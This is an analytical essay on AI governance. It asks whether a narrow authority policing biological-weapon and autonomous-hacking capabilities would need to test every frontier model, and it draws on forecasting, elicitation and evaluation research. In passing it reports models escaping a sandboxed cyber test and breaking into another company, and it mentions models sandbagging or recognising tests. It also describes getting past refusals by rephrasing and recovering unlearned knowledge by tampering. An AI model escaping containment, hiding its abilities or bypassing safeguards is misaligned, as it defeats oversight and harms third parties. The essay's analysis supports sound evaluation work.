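# Whether policing a few dangerous AI capabilities requires inspecting every frontier model

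## What is a narrow AI custodian, and what must it certify?

A narrow AI custodian is a proposed authority that would have exclusive control over a short list of dangerous AI capabilities, which might include substantial help with a biological weapon and the ability to carry out a cyberattack unaided. On paper, it would have no control over anything else people do with AI, such as translation, tutoring or ordinary programming. No such body exists. The idea appeals to people who fear both that a few AI abilities could let small groups kill very large numbers of people and that an authority strong enough to prevent this could end up running the whole field of AI.

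In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. He thought a world with ordinary policing would probably not survive, because some people would use such a device even if it ruined their own lives. He argued that a general defence against all such inventions would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. But he also described less demanding, partial defences against particular dangers. For instance, a country could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. A narrow custodian would apply the same targeted approach to AI, without monitoring everyone else.

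Some people in the AI industry fear the authority itself. Dean Ball (2026) argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal essay on an OpenAI blog, that states have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that automated force and production may remove that need. He considers the resulting concentration of power the largest long-run risk in the field. He still accepts that a small class of dangers calls for collective action, which he wants to be "as narrow and modest as possible". By this reasoning, a custodian whose remit kept growing would add to the risk.

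### The atomic precedent

The model for a narrow custodian comes from *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which advisers to the US State Department wrote in 1946. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that alone would do the "intrinsically dangerous" work: mining and refining uranium, enriching it, running the reactors that make plutonium, and research on explosives. Nations and private firms could do the rest under licence with minimal inspection, including work with medical tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors running on denatured fuel, which is hard to use in bombs. The advisers rejected a total monopoly because it "would be hard to live under" and would breed suspicion and deceit.

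They could draw their line because safe and dangerous activities differed physically. An activity counted as safe if it could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever the operator wanted, or if it came close enough to that standard that light supervision was enough. They estimated that diverting the fuel of one safe power reactor would take two or three years to yield a small number of bombs. An inspector could also tell a uranium mine from a hospital laboratory by looking at it. AI training has no such obvious difference, since the run that produces a good programming assistant may produce a model that is also good at hacking.

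*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed a large agency, even though physics helped distinguish safe atomic activities from dangerous ones. Safe power reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make, so the report put about half of all future atomic power inside the agency's monopoly. It also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and made the agency, called the Authority, responsible for regularly re-examining it.

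The plan never took effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that current proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research follow the same model and face some of the same obstacles. Other proposals borrow only the limited purpose. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international inspectorate that would focus on existential risk and leave smaller models free of licences and audits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed US law that the campaigning non-profit published on 4 December 2026, covers a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It would require independent safety testing before AI systems are used, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Both proposals have a narrow purpose but require wide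 inspection, because inspectors would examine systems that nobody yet knows to be dangerous. The objection to custodians concerns whether the purpose can stay narrow when the inspection is wide, and some terms are needed to state it exactly.

### From training run to released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of the training run that produces a model. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer then refines the model in post-training. An important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs, such as a correct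 mathematical answer or working code, and penalises it for bad ones.

A frontier run is a training run, including this later reinforcement learning, that produces a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The definition includes the later stage because an inspector who watched only pre-training would miss the source of many new abilities. Bengio and colleagues found that during 2025 improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from sheer size.

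Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released, for example to write code or run experiments. Release means giving outsiders access. Most often the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and lets customers use the model over the internet, so it can monitor their use and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall it after release, and its safeguards are easier to remove. A custodian that wrongly approves an online model can later order the developer to shut it off, but it has to judge an open-weight model correctly before release.

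### What it means to have a capability

For a custodian, a dangerous capability is an ability on its list. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno published by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". That definition is hard to turn into a list because how much a capability weakens a constraint depends on who uses the model. A state laboratory already has the materials and staff that a novice lacks.

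Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage work. The model in the protocol study therefore has the capability if the custodian defines it as helping a novice write the protocol, but if the definition is helping a novice make the virus, the laboratory trial gives no support for a positive finding, though it tested models that are now well over a year old.

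Autonomous hacking is easier to define because it takes place entirely on computers, and it has already happened. According to the CSIS guide, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Because this happened during a developer's own testing, a custodian that examined models only at release would have been too late.

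A capability evaluation is a set of tests for whether a model can do a given thing, as opposed to whether it will do it for an ordinary user. Many models refuse requests for help with weapons, but this safeguard does not remove whatever ability the model has, and users can sometimes get past it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps.

The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Testers often use scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. A tester who asks a bare model one question may well reach the opposite conclusion from one who gives the same model a computer, a week and a hundred attempts.

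The custodian needs a certificate of absence, an official finding that a model does not have a listed capability. It has exclusive control of a capability only if every model outside its hands lacks it, so somebody has to establish that for each of those models. The serious error is a false negative, a test result that clears a model which does have the capability. Developers have already found it hard to show that their own models lack a capability. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those safeguards were a way to manage a possible capability and did not certify its absence.

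### The objection in five steps

The objection is that a custodian cannot stay narrow, because finding the listed capabilities will extend its authority to all of frontier AI.

1. Nobody can tell beforehand which frontier runs will yield a listed capability.
2. A model that lacks the capability when testers examine it may gain it later, through further training, new tools, better prompts or better scaffolding.
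3. So only testing, and repeated testing, can clear a model.
4. Every frontier model is therefore a candidate for testing, including those that will turn out to be harmless.
5. Whoever must test every frontier model has power over the field.

The technical part of this argument is familiar in AI policy. In 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, made much the same case under the name of the "unexpected capabilities problem", and concluded that developers should test intensively both before and after deployment. It argued for regulation, possibly with licences, and described the reach of that regulation as modest because it would fall on a handful of well-resourced companies and put little or no burden on anyone else. The objection accepts these premises, but adds that if those few companies build all the most capable models, an authority over them has authority over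 the whole frontier. The danger, on this view, is that the regulator will come to steer the companies. This is the reverse of regulatory capture, and Anderljung and colleagues left open how worried one should be about capture itself.

The power in the last step is de facto jurisdiction, which is power over an activity that comes from practical leverage rather than a legal mandate. A developer with a finished model loses money every week it waits. If it cannot release the model without the custodian's certificate, the custodian can influence decisions unrelated to weapons or hacking just by being slow or asking for more.

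### An invented case: forty models a year

Suppose a custodian's list has two capabilities, biological weapons and autonomous hacking, and ten developers together produce 40 frontier models a year. These numbers are made up for illustration.

With 40 new models a year, or about one every nine days, and two capabilities to check, the custodian must make 80 findings a year. Repeating every test once brings the total to 160. Suppose, again only for illustration, that three of the 40 models have a listed capability. The other 37 are outside the custodian's remit, but if the objection is right, the custodian can identify them only by treating all 40 as if they were within it.

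The 40 also include only the models that the custodian knows about. A developer could produce a forty-first in a training run it has not reported. The advisers of 1946 planned to look for illicit work mainly in the supply of raw materials. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the supply of chips and electricity, which OpenAI suggested tracking in 2023. Both searches cover people who have made no declaration and may not need to make one.

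### Where the steps can fail

Each step can fail while the others stand, and the custodian that results is a different one each time.

The custodian can rule out a training run in advance if it has a reliable sign that the run will not produce a model that can hack, such as a limit on computing power or the absence of certain training data. It does not have to predict which runs will produce one. If such a sign cleared 30 of the 40 models, the custodian would have to deal with only the other ten.

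If training runs stay unpredictable but a model's abilities are fixed by the end of testing, the custodian still has to meet all ten developers, but only once per model. Eighty findings would complete the year's work, and the custodian would have no reason to follow later updates, new scaffolding or what people do with downloaded copies.

The claim that only testing can clear a model could be wrong in two ways. Other evidence, such as records of what went into the training, might be enough, in which case the custodian could read documents and leave most models alone. Alternatively, testing might be unable to clear a model because false negatives are too common. That would be worse for the narrow custodian than the objection itself, because it would have to either accept that some dangerous models get through or treat every frontier model as dangerous and take control of all 40.

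There is also a gap between the fourth step and the fifth, because a model can be a candidate for testing without being tested. Under random inspection, the custodian checks a randomly chosen part of the chips, models or records. It might examine ten of the 40 models and rely on developers not knowing which ten. This deters developers who know they have something to hide, but it does little about a capability that the developer has not noticed.

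Finally, testing every model may not give the custodian much power. The law could set it a deadline, limit it to a yes-or-no answer on two capabilities, and allow appeals to a court. Alternatively, the law could allow self-certification, in which a developer formally states, based on its own tests, that a model meets the rules, or it could have outside assessors do the testing. Testers would then still examine all 40 models, but no single body would decide when the ten developers could release them.

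## Can anyone tell in advance which training runs will produce dangerous capabilities?

The first step of the objection, that nobody can predict which runs will be dangerous, rests on what Anderljung and colleagues called the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power, parameters and data, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. Their examples were harmless, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. But if abilities like these can appear without warning, the ability to design a pathogen might too.

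Because of this unpredictability, they defined a frontier model as one that could have dangerous capabilities, whether or not it does, and advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might have them. This puts all frontier models under oversight, though better forecasting could narrow its scope.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Much of the early evidence came from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. They plotted the scores of several model families against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of short sums, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped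 at about 2 × 10²² operations.

In one case, experts guessed wrong about why a model lacked an ability. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of recognizing whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but about eight times the training compute, then scored above chance. A regulator who trusted the developers' explanation would have had good reason to clear PaLM in advance.

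A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored the GPT-3 models' answers to some multiplication and addition problems by the number of wrong digits, the jump disappeared and scores rose smoothly with model size. They also tested the models on more questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic got some answers right, more often than chance would explain.

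Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They accepted that exact scoring could hide gradual gains, and had found such gains themselves in six tasks. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, and pointed out that knowing about the gradual gains did not help predict the scale at which the score would start to rise.

Whether capabilities appear suddenly is still disputed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used smooth scores, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, and still found that performance rose sharply only when the training error fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on several continuous measures at once. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook-style survey from October 2026,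 still describes the suddenness as contested.

### How a smooth gain can bring a sudden danger

Both sides can be right about the same model. Suppose a task requires a model to succeed at k independent steps, each with probability p. The model then completes the task with probability p^k. Schaeffer and colleagues used this formula for sums, treating each digit as a step. A long cyberattack may take many more steps than a sum has digits.

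| Chance of success per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

From the top row to the bottom, the chance of completing each step rises by a tenth, while the chance of completing all 50 steps rises more than a hundredfold. Researchers who score single steps therefore see steady progress where those who score finished attacks see an ability appear from almost nothing. The custodian has to care about finished attacks, because those do the damage.

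In principle the custodian could measure single steps and calculate the rest, but the calculation magnifies small errors. A forecaster who expects a success rate of 0.98 per step would predict that the 50-step attack works 36% of the time, but the correct figure is 22% if the true rate is 0.97 and 61% if it is 0.99. Measuring the finished attack directly is also difficult while success is rare. A model with a rate of 0.90 per step has about a 60% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, so testers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one remedy, a method called PassUntil, which repeats a task until the model succeeds so that testers can measure very low success rates in small models and extrapolate from them.

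Real tasks do not follow the formula exactly, because some steps are much harder than others and a model that notices a mistake can try again. But the pattern does occur in practice. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on reasoning problems in Korean. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations and then rose sharply. In one set of problems the last step was a simple division, which should not require a large model. The paper suggests that smaller models failed because errors accumulated across the earlier steps.

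### How large the forecasting errors are

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting benchmark scores. The researchers fitted each method to the older of 38 existing models and checked its predictions against the newer ones. Two methods predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general capability, such as a single number summarizing what a model's scores on different tests have in common, and then used that to predict the score on a particular test.

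For the frontier models, the best method had a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Predicting directly from compute gave an error of about 12 points, and the worst method missed by about 20. These estimates are rough because there were few frontier models to check against.

The best method started from the release date. That helps estimate when the frontier will reach some level, but it gives the same forecast to every frontier model released on the same day. A custodian that wants to exempt 30 of 40 models therefore can't use it to choose which 30.

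Pimpale and colleagues also made a forecast relevant to the custodian's list. They predicted that in January 2026 the best models would solve 55% to 66% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from professional-level competitions, depending on how much effort testers put into elicitation. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 100%. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 exercises, three months after the forecast date. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their method ignored the gains from using more computation when a model is run. Still, a custodian relying on the forecast would have expected about a third of the exercises to remain unsolved.

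Attempts to predict a model's capabilities from the properties of its training run have had mixed results. Developers routinely train small models to predict how large ones will turn out, but *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes the results as "not always reliable". According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), predicting performance on particular tasks is much noisier than predicting overall training error, and models with similar training compute can differ widely because of post-training. A custodian that knew only the size of a run would therefore lack much of the information needed to predict the model's abilities.

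Some methods do much better on particular tasks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accurately predicted scores from training compute and the amount of information in the prompt, but it tested this on versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) comes closer to what a narrow custodian would want. Training error normally averages over every word in a text, and most of those words have little to do with any given ability. The researchers gave more weight to the words that mattered for a particular task, and fitted a curve from this weighted error to the task score. They could then predict a model's score during training with a typical error of about one percentage point (a mean squared error of 0.0001). But the forecaster needs measurements from the model during training.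 A custodian that asked for them from every frontier run would already be inspecting every run, though this might take less work than full tests.

### What Anthropic saw coming in Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case so far of a model acquiring something close to a listed capability. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anyone predicting from Opus 4.6's score alone would probably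 have cleared Mythos Preview.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a programme to give defenders access to the model, offers the same explanation. Outsiders cannot check it fully, because the training data are proprietary, and some of the ordinary programming practice may have resembled hacking. But it is plausible, because a programmer has to understand how a flaw works to repair it, and that is also most of what an attacker has to understand.

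Anthropic foresaw part of this. Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities, so Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review, its first, before letting staff use an early version widely. The leap in hacking became clear when Anthropic tested the model.

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also considered Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The earlier trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level of hacking around November 2026, so someone following it would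 have known that this level was coming, but not which model would reach it.

Even examining the model partway through its development might have misled a forecaster. Epoch AI notes that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. A single forecast for "hacking" would also have hidden how uneven the gains were. Epoch AI found a clear advance in writing exploits but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws, because companies had also started to spend far more on looking for them.

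Here too, how sudden progress looks depends on how it is scored. One benchmark in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) counts successful exploits among 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview managed 157, against 15 for Opus 4.6. Another adds up the money a model could steal, in a simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. On that benchmark, the total for Anthropic's models had been growing along a fairly steady exponential curve, doubling every 1.1 months up to late 2025 and every 0.7 months after that. Progress looks much smoother on the second benchmark, but it would not have been easy to forecast from either. Over six months, the slower rate multiplies the total by about 44 and the faster rate by about 380.

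### When an accurate forecast widens the mandate

The record so far supports a weak version of the first step. People can forecast roughly when the frontier will reach a given level of capability, but they have not shown that they can tell in advance which training runs will reach it. If that remains true, all 40 models in the invented case are candidates for testing.

However, better forecasting might not help, because abilities may rise together and so be hard to separate. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) summarises 2024 research in which Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, which suggests a general factor like the one psychologists find in human test scores. If hacking and biological skill follow this factor closely, the custodian could predict danger from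 a general capability index and might need few specialised tests. But the index would pick out the most capable models, which are the frontier models.

Suppose, in the example of the 40 models, that a model can hack autonomously once it passes a fixed score on such an index, and that three of the 40 pass it in the first year. As frontier models improve, all 40 may pass a year or two later. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. The custodian's list would still have only two entries, but every new frontier model would fall under it, including those that people mainly want for tutoring or translation. The objection would then not need its first step, because the custodian would have to cover all of them even though prediction worked.

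A forecast based on general capability is therefore most accurate when it is least needed, because the frontier is either so far below the dangerous level that every model is cleared or so far above it that none is. When the frontier is near that level, the custodian has to distinguish between models of similar capability, and general indices are bad at this. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) presents a benchmark of forecasting skill whose combined score has a correlation of 0.86 across 24 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used general measure. It nevertheless concludes that the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones but leaves the rank of any single model uncertain. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own general index, on which Mythos Preview had wide error bars because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it.

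The custodian could keep its mandate narrower even if danger follows general capability. It could raise its threshold as defences improve, and Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Or it could control access to the dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model alone. Anthropic already does something similar through its Cyber Verification Program, expanded in October 2026, which gives qualifying security professionals versions of its models with fewer blocks on hacking requests. Other customers get the ordinary safeguards. A custodian could decide who qualifies, and it would then have to judge whether each developer's safeguards work. That is a narrower job than controlling the model, but it still involves every frontier model. Controlling access would also do little for open-weight models.

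### Forecasting one capability at a time

The custodian could clear a strong model beforehand only with a forecast specific to a listed capability. The obvious evidence is what went into the training. If a developer trained a model on thousands of exercises in writing exploits, an inspector could reasonably expect it to be good at that. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models out of their proposal partly for this reason. Someone who builds a model to search for toxic molecules foresees the harm, and the law can deal with that person directly.

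It is harder to clear a training run from its records than to flag one. The Mythos Preview case is strong evidence against relying on records to rule out hacking ability, because an inspector who looked for hacking exercises and found none would have cleared the model. To be safe, the inspector would have to treat training in programming, reasoning and long independent work as warning signs, and nearly all frontier developers want their models to have those skills.

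For biological weapons the approach looks more promising, at least in principle. Much of the relevant knowledge is in a specialised literature that a developer could leave out of the training data, and an inspector could check that the developer had done so. The gap in the model's knowledge may not last, since a capable model might work out some of the missing material from general biology, and users might supply the rest after release through search tools or further training. A custodian might therefore be able to exempt some models from biological testing while testing all of them for hacking.

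Another method tries to make an ability appear in smaller models than usual. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes 2024 work by Snell and colleagues, who did this by giving smaller models further training on a task, then used the shift to predict when the ability would appear without that training. Developers can use this method to forecast a single capability before the large run. A custodian using it would have to train small models to hack or to plan work with pathogens, and train a new set whenever developers changed their methods.

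Forecasting should become easier once one model has a capability, since the custodian can then study how its developer produced it. Anderljung and colleagues expected this to help identify risky runs even among models behind the frontier. It would help most with imitators that use similar training methods. But Wei and colleagues pointed out that better training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears. A limit based on the computing power used to train the first dangerous model would miss later models that reached the same ability with less.

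## Can testing show that a model lacks a capability?

If the records of a training run can't rule out a dangerous capability, the custodian has to test the finished model. Success in a test is much stronger evidence than failure. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer even once, without cheating, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it.

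High scores need some checking too. According to the CSIS guide, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for solutions to the hacking test they were taking. A high score obtained that way would have been weak evidence of hacking ability, although the break-in itself was better evidence than the test could have provided.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. Testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have drawn out a model's best performance. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may learn what it lacks from material in the prompt. Testers may also overlook a threat. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing cannot remove these limits as long as testers judge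 models only by their observed behaviour.

Taken alone, this would make it impossible to certify that a model lacks a capability. But Barnett and Thiergart concede that, to prevent misuse by people, testers do not need to find the most a model could ever do. They only need to be better than attackers at drawing out its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible in principle, more easily against amateurs than against states, but did not think the tests of 2024 achieved it. The concession does not cover a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found. On this point, a certificate that a model cannot help people with biological weapons is therefore easier to defend than one that it cannot hack autonomously.

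### How many failures are enough

Testing can miss a capability by chance. If a model succeeds at an attack with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. When testers see no success in n attempts, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n when n is large. A hundred failures in a row are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%.

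A test can miss a capability that an attacker could find by trying more times. If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, a 100-attempt test has about a 90% chance of producing no successes, since 0.999^100 is about 0.90. Someone who tries 3,000 times with the same model has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts in the test, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 3,000 tries at that rate |
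|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 26% |
| 175,000 | 0.0017% | 5% |

To hold such an attacker to a 5% chance of success, testers need nearly 60 times as many attempts as the attacker makes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, reports that an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). At that price, the attacker would spend $30,000 on a single task and the testers would spend $1.75 million.

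The custodian is in the worst position when an attacker can tell which attempt worked and can tolerate the failures. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that well-resourced attackers could make hundreds of attempts in private, for instance when searching published code for flaws. Making that many attempts on a live system would probably get them detected.

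In biology, someone with 3,000 draft protocols would need a laboratory to find the one that works. Feedback helps even in written tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models could answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, as often as they liked. Repeated answers raised the share of problems solved by about 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by about 9 points when they were not. Very rare successes therefore probably matter more for hacking than for biological weapons.

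Testers can also learn more from a small sample than the 3/n bound suggests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model did not give one on a particular try. They then extrapolated from how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

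A factor of ten is a large error for a certificate. These forecasts also concerned whether a model would give an answer, which depends on its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Both the forecasts and the 3/n bound assume that users' prompts resemble the testers' prompts. If testers use a poor prompt, even 175,000 failures are weak evidence about what the model would do with a good one.

### When the test was at fault

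A case from 2024 shows how large this error can be. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. Google researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding in their Naptime project. Barnett and Thiergart report that it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and 100% with several. A custodian that relied on the original score could easily have cleared the model.

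Like scaffolding and other testing choices, the limit on how many tokens a model may use can hold its score down. Until late 2025 this limit made little difference to hacking tests, because models tended to get stuck early and waste any extra tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular then found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold.

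A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability* (2026), shows the same effect in terms of time. It estimates the longest hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best current models, it rose from about 2 hours to about 14. If the legal limit had been eight hours, those models would have passed with the smaller budget and failed with the larger one.

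Low token budgets distort test results most for long attacks, which a custodian has most reason to worry about. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, while an hour's work takes millions and a week's work billions. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. If a week-long attack needs billions of tokens, every model will fail a test that stops at 50 million.

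The obvious remedy is to raise the token budget until the score stops improving, but on some tests scores have not levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues tried this with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the scores of all six models tested levelled off within the usual budget. On AISI's hacking exercises, the scores of all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) also found no levelling off in simulated attacks on whole networks.

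A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit than one that is still rising, but only for that way of using the model. On HealthBench, where more tokens hardly helped, letting models revise their answers raised results by about 14 points. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. A custodian could use these budgets to decide when it could reasonably stop adding tokens, though it would still have to consider prompts, tools and further training.

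### How much access testers need

Anyone with an ordinary account can prove that a model has a capability by getting it to do the task once. To certify that the model lacks the capability, testers have to rule out other reasons it might have failed, and most of these can't be ruled out with an ordinary account.

| Possible reason for the failure | Access that helps testers check it |
|---|---|
| The model refused to help | A version of the model without training in refusal |
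| It misunderstood the task or had trouble with a tool | Its reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a problem |
| It succeeds too rarely for a short test to catch | The probabilities it gives to each possible next token |
| The prompts did not bring out its ability | Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task |
| It has knowledge that questions alone cannot reach | Its parameters and internal activity |

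*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these kinds of access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can only query a model and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a partial view of the model's internal workings. White-box access adds a full view of those workings and more control over training. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, because testers who can only sample outputs can try only a tiny part of what users might ask.

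An experiment on a small open-weight model supports this. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight techniques to make the model forget biological knowledge with dangerous uses, then tried to recover it. Prompts alone recovered little. Changing the model directly brought back most of the knowledge in nearly every case. Testers who could only prompt the model would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

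Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning usually recovered more capability than the best prompts did. Testers can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate cautiously what an attacker might achieve with prompts nobody has tried. This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart, because it gives something close to an upper bound on what prompts can do. But the finding comes from multiple-choice questions put to one small model. Fine-tuning also needs examples of the task, and as Barnett and Thiergart observe, nobody can supply examples of an undiscovered kind of attack.

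Testers who fine-tune a model for dangerous work are trying to build what the custodian exists to control, and if they succeed, they have to keep it from leaking. Developers also worry about their trade secrets.

Outside testers have had much less access than they would need to show that a model lacks a capability. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside testers trying full white-box methods on a closed frontier model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With so little time, testers can usually find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

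Some models can also recognise tests or underperform in them, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe.

### Arguing that a model is unable

Some failures are still more informative than others. If a model with good tools and plenty of attempts cannot find a simple flaw in a short program, it is very unlikely to be able to break into a power company. Testers can clear such a model with confidence because better elicitation would have to improve it enormously before it became dangerous.

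*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formal argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and is common in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The template uses an inability argument, which is that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

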